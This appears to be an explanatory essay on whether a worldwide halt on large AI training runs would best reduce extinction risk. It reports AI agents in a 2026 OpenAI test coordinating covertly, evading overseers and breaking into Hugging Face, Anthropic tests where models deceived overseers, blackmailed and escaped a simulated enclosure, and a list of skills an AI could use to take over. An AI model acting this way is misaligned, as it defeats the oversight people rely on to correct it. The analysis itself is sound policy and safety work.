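# Would halting large AI training runs do most to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI?

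## What is a large training run, and what would it mean to halt one?

Enormous computations called training runs produce the most capable AI systems, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and politicians have proposed that governments stop the largest of these runs, because they fear that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Some hold the stronger view that a worldwide halt would lower the probability of human extinction from AI more than any other action could. That view can be wrong even if a halt would help, because another action might help more, or help nearly as much and be far easier to bring about.

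Much of the argument about halting AI training is confused from the start because people who say "pause" may mean a six-month break, a treaty lasting decades, or a rule about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

### How a training run works

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with fixed rules for the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Computers find these numbers during a training run. Pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, uses text and other data. The computers have the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well and has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else, because these help it predict.

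The next stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons step by step or operates a computer. Engineers may continue training the model on hand-picked examples (fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

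Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives much the same account in the company's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later techniques draw them out, though he concedes that newer methods can blur the line between the stages.

### Counting the size of a run

Developers and regulators measure a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. The near-identical FLOPS is a measure of speed, operations per second, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out. Anyone who knows the hardware can work out the total:

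training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of running

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It typically lies between 30 and 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation* (Epoch is a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of AI models) concerns iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which could mean 250 chips for ten days. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, Epoch assumes a utilisation of 0.3, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

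2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts usually use as a unit for counting AI hardware, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. A modern run that used 100,000 of these chips for 100 days, at 40% of that peak rate, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 43,000 times the iGPT-L total.

When the hardware is secret, researchers can instead estimate a training run's computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The six is there because, for each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computers work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. When those numbers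 are missing too, Epoch infers the computation from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models of known size.

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, except the one for Grok 4, which comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
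| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative; probably 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶) |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

In September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run. No public estimate seems to exist for the leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is the latest frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability so far) according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The hardware for a much larger run exists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. By the same arithmetic as before, a hundred days on that site would yield about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total. It is not publicly known whether any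 company has used that much compute on one model.

### Why the largest runs get the attention

Developers have mostly made AI more capable by making it bigger. Epoch, which describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that more computation has consistently improved performance. Pachocki describes the same trend using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen data (lower is better). GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. The abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that OpenAI now calls transformative appeared below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that these skills would appear at those levels. This is a large part of why some people want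 to stop a run before it starts rather than test the model afterwards.

The size of a training run is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. Capabilities still improved during the slow years. On Epoch's combined index of test results, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning models" came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The advantage of reasoning models comes largely from post-training and extra computation at inference, so a good part of the progress of 2024 and 2025 probably did not come from bigger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI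 models gone?* also notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, without making it markedly better than smaller rivals.

OpenAI attributes the speed-up of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator who attributes much of the wider acceleration in AI research to getting more out of each operation. Large runs have been the main route to new capabilities, then, but halting only those runs would leave other routes open.

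Only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model now costs, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million, for research, training and inference together. This concentration makes a halt thinkable, but runs of any fixed size do not stay concentrated in so few companies. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects from current trends that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

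### What "extinction from AI" means

AI could do great harm in many ways, most of which would not cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists economic upheaval, wars provoked by new weapons, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and AI-assisted tyranny. Scher and colleagues write that these could be unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity would probably survive them. In each case, a person or government is misusing AI as a tool. Humanity would also survive accidents with limited damage, such as a faulty system crashing a power grid.

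The extinction argument concerns loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and are so capable that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Scher and colleagues describe two ways everyone might then die. The systems might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI. Or people might die as a side effect, for example if a system pursuing another goal takes over the land, energy and materials they need to live. The UK government's AI Security Institute also warned in December 2025 of a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The Labour peer Hunt cites this warning in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to support his own proposal.

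The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters for judging a halt, although it is not perfectly sharp, since someone could in principle use an AI's help to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Stopping new training runs does little to prevent criminals from misusing models that already exist. But loss of control on the scale of extinction would require systems more capable than today's, and a halt would prevent developers from training them.

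### Five proposals that share a word

When people talk of a pause, two of the texts they have in mind are the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), both from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California details a version of an indefinite halt. Pauses by a single country or company, and "pacing", are more loosely defined groups of ideas.

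| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023 letter) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, with a government moratorium if they do not act quickly | At least six months | The end of the period, which laboratories would spend writing shared safety protocols |
| Indefinite worldwide halt | Training above a set amount of computation, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Every country, in a coalition under the US and China | No fixed term, possibly decades | A way to develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk |
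| Prohibition on superintelligence (2025 statement) | Development of superintelligence only | Everyone, by implication | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Pause by one country or company | Its own frontier training, or whatever part it chooses | That country or company | As long as it chooses | Its own decision |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly or wait at agreed limits | Frontier developers, ideally all of them | As long as safety work lags behind | Progress in understanding and monitoring AI |

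The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter appeared about a week after GPT-4. More than 1,100 people had signed it when Kahn reported on it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), and the total later passed 31,000. The institute asked for less than many people assumed. It wrote that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and it added in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request would affect only a very small pool of actors and no product already on the market. It suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold of computation. It also admitted that building the regulators, audits and liability rules on its list would take longer than six months, but it hoped a short pause would get competitors talking and prompt politicians to act. The six months ended in September 2023 without a pause.

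An indefinite halt has no set end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for one in 2023, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues shows what it might involve. The draft would cap the size of runs and restrict research into better algorithms, since better algorithms let a small run do what once took a large one. Its condition for lifting the halt is too open-ended to imply a date. A proposal's wording doesn't show which kind of halt its measures could support. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their scheme a "Compute Pause Button" and describe the stop as temporary, but the measures they propose (caps built into chips, a register of who owns them, and export controls) would serve an indefinite halt just as well.

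The 2025 statement is one sentence long and calls for prohibiting an outcome, whereas the letter would have stopped an activity. By the institute's count, more than 134,000 people have signed it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a demand for adequate safety measures. That release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble describes something a good deal further off, AI that can "significantly" outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

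It is harder to know in advance which training run would cross the line, and people who sign the same statement can disagree about whether next year's frontier run would be legal. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way of putting the statement into practice. Because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, they set their limit below the size of several models already in use, which turns a ban on superintelligence into a halt on large runs. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, reads the same demand more narrowly. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he backs a UK bill of September 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence, and says that other AI development, including for defence, should continue.

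A pause by one country or company is the easiest kind to declare, but others can also make it pointless most easily by catching up. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt observes that there is no sign of them doing so.

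Pacing is the least demanding proposal. In July 2026, over 1,290 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In Pachocki's version, developers would agree not to cross certain limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

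### What would keep running

All of these proposals would let people keep using existing AI models, including those behind ChatGPT and its competitors. They would also allow narrow systems, which do one kind of job such as reading medical scans or predicting the shapes of proteins, as long as developers can train them within whatever limit applies. The treaty draft, which is the strictest on this point, would move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into monitored facilities, where inspectors could check that the machines were running old models and not training new ones.

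## Why do some people think a halt would do most to prevent extinction?

The main argument for a worldwide halt is that it would give researchers more time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Supporters expect companies to be able to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to do this. Most other precautions would then depend on safety research being finished in time.

Yudkowsky (2023) made this case in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023 as the Future of Life Institute released its letter calling for a six-month pause. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that it took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that working out how to make a superhuman system safe, meaning only that it would not kill everybody, could take at least half that long. He therefore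 called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for a ceiling on training computation that would come down as algorithms improved.

Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma, who lead two campaign groups, reached a similar conclusion later that year. They wanted governments to forbid the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, a limit that today's leading models passed long ago. Barnett and Scher, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its fullest policy treatment, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Put together, these texts contain five premises:

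1. Present methods may produce superintelligence, possibly within a few years.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that a superintelligence would have the aims its developers intend.
3. If its aims were wrong, people could not correct the mistake afterwards.
4. It would then kill everyone, whoever had built it.
5. Building it takes large training runs, which few organisations can carry out and others can detect.

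If the first four are true, building superintelligence soon would probably be fatal. The fifth gives governments a way to prevent it. People who think a halt would do more than other measures compare what each one needs in order to work. Alignment research (work on making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend) helps only if it succeeds before superintelligence arrives. Putting the most careful company or country in the lead helps only if that company or country can align what it builds. Barten and Meindertsma described carrying on as betting everyone's lives that the companies will solve an open scientific problem. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, calls an international ban on more powerful systems the main action to take and says other measures "may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable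 level".

The argument can matter even if its premises are uncertain. Suppose a reader gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 41% chance of extinction if development continues. A reader who gives one of the four only 20% ends up at about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on most of the argument and still disagree widely about the danger.

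### Present methods may lead to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares see no reason for AI progress to stop at human level, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026), which describes their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in a June interview that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

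The best reason for doubt is that models have improved fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and this skill may not carry over to "fuzzy" tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. A computer can quickly check a proof or test a program, but there is no quick test of whether a research direction was wise or a ten-year plan sound. Models might therefore become superhuman at mathematics but have mediocre judgement. Irving calls this the largest uncertainty in his forecast and accepts that progress could take 10 to 20 years, though he thinks people overstate the problem.

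One reason to side with him is that much of AI research is programming, which can be checked. A model with poor judgement might still help build a better successor, which would then help build the next one (recursive self-improvement). Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into this loop, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

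AI researchers as a whole have also moved their forecasts earlier, though they started from much later dates. Since 2016, the AI Impacts project has asked them when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the first survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, conducted in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But the typical answer for when machines could take over every *occupation* was 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions, so neither date deserves much trust.

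The case for a halt is weaker if AI that could cause extinction is further away. With twenty years to work, researchers would have a fair chance of solving alignment before such AI is built, and a halt would lose much of its advantage over measures that depend on a solution.

### Nobody can yet ensure its aims

Engineers don't write aims into a modern AI system, and any aims it has are a by-product of training. Barnett and Scher say researchers cannot inspect these aims properly and do not know how to do so even in principle. People at AI companies concede much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

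Irving told Reed that the companies train a model towards a generally good character, have models help to supervise other models so that oversight keeps pace with ability, and watch closely for bad behaviour so that they can train it away. Irving thinks this combination could work, but he worries that all the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Once a system is better than the people checking it, he expects its behaviour to change in ways that researchers cannot predict from today's experiments.

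Irving illustrated this with Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did so fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry too, it still answered questions decently, but it also readily wrote horrible racist poems. The good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Irving accepts that good behaviour may carry over better as models improve, but he doesn't think anyone should count on it.

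Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has long been more hopeful. Irving says they argued about this in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought developers could train a model on a lot of good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to extend to new situations. If he is right, the argument's central claim is wrong, because the risk depends on how a company builds its systems, and a careful company could build a safe superintelligence without a halt. Still, he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

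Rohin Shah, a former DeepMind colleague of Irving's, is hopeful for a different reason. He argues that developers mostly train models on tasks that would last a week or at most a month. Taking over the world would not pay off in that time, so training should not teach models to try. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving about this argument, he called it "completely wrong". Neither man can settle this by experiment, because no one has yet trained a model that is better than people at everything.

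The best-known evidence on this premise is from July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening, and that hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet. An August investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

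A leading company gave its AI systems a task, and they pursued it in a way that the company did not intend and failed to notice. This supports the premise, but it also counts against plans that rely on monitoring.

METR judged that the agents in the incident attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The test called for hacking, so they were doing roughly what OpenAI had asked, but against a target it had not chosen. The incident therefore does not show that the agents were hostile to people or sought power for its own sake. It also exposed gaps in OpenAI's test procedures, which a company can fix without a halt. In Anthropic's laboratory tests, models have deceived their overseers, resorted to blackmail in simulated settings, and broken out of a simulated enclosure to steal passwords. Financial Express notes that these tests were controlled and also do not show an immediate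 threat of extinction.

### A failure could not be corrected afterwards

Engineers usually learn from failures, such as collapsed bridges and exploded rockets, and improve the next design. Yudkowsky's central claim is that this stops working with superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody alive to make a second attempt. Irving similarly argues that when an experiment to raise a model's abilities goes wrong, the developers get a weak model and try again, but a serious enough failure of alignment may be permanent.

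For the failure to be permanent, the system would have to resist correction. In TIME, Irving listed four skills he thinks would be enough for a superintelligence to kill everyone (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Hacking would let it take over computers and move between them, so switching off one machine would achieve little. Persuasion would let it get people to act for it. It would also need to conceal its thoughts, and its many copies would have to plan together. He points out that companies deliberately train for very similar skills.

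Greater intelligence does not guarantee that AI would win a conflict with people, however. A modest chess player can beat the world's best program if the program starts without its queen, and people have a similar advantage because they control nearly all the power stations, factories and armies. The usual reply is that people are giving up this control. David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy, including the power to decide whom to kill in war.

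A better objection is that the fatal failure may not be the first one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If abilities grow gradually, systems should misbehave badly enough to alarm people while they are still weak enough to stop. The Hugging Face attack looks like an example, since people discovered, contained and studied it. MIRI's *Summary* replies that such a warning is not guaranteed before a disaster. That is true, but there have been several warnings in 2026, and each one makes Yudkowsky's description of a single blind attempt a little less accurate.

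Some well-placed people think little time is left for learning. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

### It would kill people whoever built it

This premise explains why the halt has to be worldwide. If a superintelligence obeyed its maker, each country would have a strong reason to build one first. Yudkowsky argues that no one can truly own the technology, and that it would kill Americans and Chinese alike. According to MIRI's summary, even if the United States won the race and used its AI to dominate everyone else, its victory would not last, because the AI systems themselves would eventually hold the power.

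Barten and Meindertsma illustrated how people might die as a side effect by pointing to what humans do to other species. Humans rarely set out to exterminate an animal, but it loses its habitat when they farm and build.

Critics doubt the practical steps in these predictions. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, objects that evidence must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong, and that the predictions of doom are too vague for that. In the same article, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, considers the most common story, in which an AI designs a plague. He compares making a virus to building Lego without instructions, and says that one wrong temperature or one step out of order ruins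 the whole thing. He adds that inventing drugs would be easy if design were enough.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that people in laboratories already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system could trick someone into making the virus. Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Both replies explain how an AI without a body could get the virus made, but they are a weaker answer to Xing's point that biology requires many failed experiments, which take time and attract attention. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer of them, but nobody knows how many fewer.

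Losing control of AI also might not lead to extinction. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and he says that then "most people could die". It would be a catastrophe if most people died, or if everyone lived on without any power, and a halt would help to prevent both outcomes. But neither is extinction, so anyone arguing about extinction has to count them separately.

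### Large training runs are necessary, rare and visible

One reason to target training runs, according to Barnett and Scher, is that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. MIRI adds that the supply chain for those chips depends on few suppliers, and warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before controls are in place. Irving thinks the agreement of fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could be enough to slow frontier AI development substantially.

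The number of companies that can carry out a run of any given size is growing fast, so this advantage will shrink. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may come from post-training and inference, as much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 did, without a new large run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already been trained, so a ban on new runs would not have stopped them.

Hubinger says the risk from currently available models is low, which suggests that they will not cause extinction if left unchanged. But developers would keep working on them during a halt. They could give the models better tools, train them further on particular skills, or run more copies. They could also use them for AI research, to look for algorithms efficient enough that a training run within the legal limit could produce the kind of model the halt was meant to prevent.

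Yudkowsky anticipated the last of these dangers by proposing a ceiling on computation that would fall over time. MIRI would also restrict the publication of better algorithms and steer leading researchers towards safer work. Barnett and Scher's halt covers the use of dangerous frontier systems as well as their development. These additions answer the objection reasonably well, but they also change the proposal. A halt on large training runs alone would delay the danger, perhaps by a few years, and leave a good part of the risk in place. It is much more plausible that a halt would do most to prevent extinction if governments supervised research as well as computers.

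### How likely is extinction?

How people judge a halt depends heavily on the size of the risk. A LessWrong forum user commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought nearly everyone would reject Yudkowsky's programme if the risk were about 1%, and nearly everyone would accept it at 50% or more.

The estimates below come from Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, and reports by Financial Express, International Business Times Australia and Portfolio.

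| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI; actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide it |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity within 10 years |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans within 10 years |
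| AI Impacts survey of researchers | December 2024, published September 2026 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Future AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power |

None of these people calculated their number from data. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports that Irving said for some years that the risk was between 10% and 90%, because he did not trust himself to be more exact, and then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. His 50% is therefore closer to an admission that he doesn't know than to a forecast, and he wrote in TIME that he was not claiming precision. Hubinger was giving a personal opinion in a social media post, and Anthropic has not adopted it. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and he has called such numbers wild guesses.

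The survey is the most systematic of the five. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. The median for the general question was 5% a year earlier. But people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and staff at leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 10% isn't an estimate of extinction alone.

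Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. There are no past cases to count, and no tested theory to use instead. Forecasters with good records don't solve this, since skill at predicting next year's elections may not extend to events without precedent. Their answers also disagree. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, and a study in which 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, put the chance of extinction by AI before the end of this century at 0.38%. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, suspects that the low figure is nearer the truth. She concludes from the disagreement that we can learn little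 about the world from the predictions.

She is right that the estimates are weak evidence. But uncertainty about the risk doesn't show that AI is safe, and few people would board an aircraft whose designers disagreed about whether it had a 0.4% or a 50% chance of crashing. Almost all the estimates are of the risk as things stand, which is a bigger problem for the claim that a halt would do most to reduce it. Turner added that it "depends on what we do next", and none of the figures shows how much a halt, or anything else, would reduce the risk.

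### Comparing a halt with three other futures

Barnett and Scher come closest to making that comparison. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each: loss of control, misuse by criminals or rogue states, war between great powers, and "lock-in", such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

In the first future, countries build an "off switch" made up of the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. At some point they use it to impose a halt, which might last decades. In the second, the US government runs a national project to reach superintelligence first and take control of AI worldwide. The third, "light-touch", is close to the present, with companies making most of the decisions. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too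 far ahead.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The first column is the most relevant to extinction, and its ratings follow almost directly from the five premises. A national project and light-touch regulation both continue towards superintelligence without a solution to alignment, so both are rated "high". Sabotage slows everyone down, but only while countries can observe and reach each other's projects. MIRI concludes that a global halt is "the only sufficient response".

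The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which they say follow mainly from the descriptions of the scenarios. Someone who shares Amodei's confidence in good training would rate the first column differently, which might change the ranking. The table also leaves out a world in which companies slow down together, and one in which governments license large runs and stop them only at signs of danger. A halt could therefore beat the table's three alternatives without being the best option available. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but that figure combines the two positions, so it doesn't show how many favour a halt.

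Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy", because someone must still use the extra time to work out how to develop AI safely. They also accept that governments do not yet have the will to impose one, which is why they are asking for the off switch now. The "low" in the first column applies to a halt that the world has agreed on and kept. They give no rating for one that starts late, covers half the world, or collapses after five years.

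## Could a halt make extinction more likely?

An incomplete or short-lived halt might leave people in more danger than no halt at all. Belrose (2023) argued this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of an online debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, another participant, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher), warned that a temporary halt could become permanent.

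Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, has since weighed these dangers at length in *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* (2026). He takes most of them seriously but still concludes that the world should try hard to put itself in a position to stop AI development when safety requires it.

### A sudden jump when the halt ends

During a halt on training, factories could keep making AI chips, which companies would use to run existing models. Once the halt ended, companies could switch all those chips to training at the same time, and the next models might be far more capable than the last. People call this unused training capacity an overhang.

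A halt could increase the risk by leading developers to skip intermediate models. When abilities grow gradually, developers can find and correct faults in each model, then use it to help check the next one. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in ability, which leave no time for this.

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's training run, and the computation available for one run doubles every year. Doubling is a cautious assumption, since Epoch reports fivefold yearly growth. The table compares steady growth with two versions of a five-year halt.

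| | Largest run in year 0 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Growth during year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 2 times |
| Halt, chip production continues | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 64 times |
| Halt, stock of chips capped | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2 times |

If chip production continues during the halt, the largest training run grows as much in the following year as it otherwise would have in six, so by year 6 it is as big as it would have been without a halt. If governments cap the stock of chips, growth resumes at its old pace after the halt, and runs reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in year 10 instead of year 5.

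The cap would also have to cover replacement chips. Belrose expects the amount of computation a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, so a company that replaced its chips after five years could get about four times as much computation from the same budget.

Better algorithms could create a much larger overhang than better chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, each operation would accomplish about 180 times as much after five years (20 to 4,000 times across the full range). Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on computation would stop developers from using these improvements during the halt, but the improvements would accumulate and all become usable when it ended. Only slowing the research would both limit the use of better algorithms during the halt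 and prevent this buildup.

There is little historical support for overhang. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and rapid catching up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers were developing jet engines for military aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

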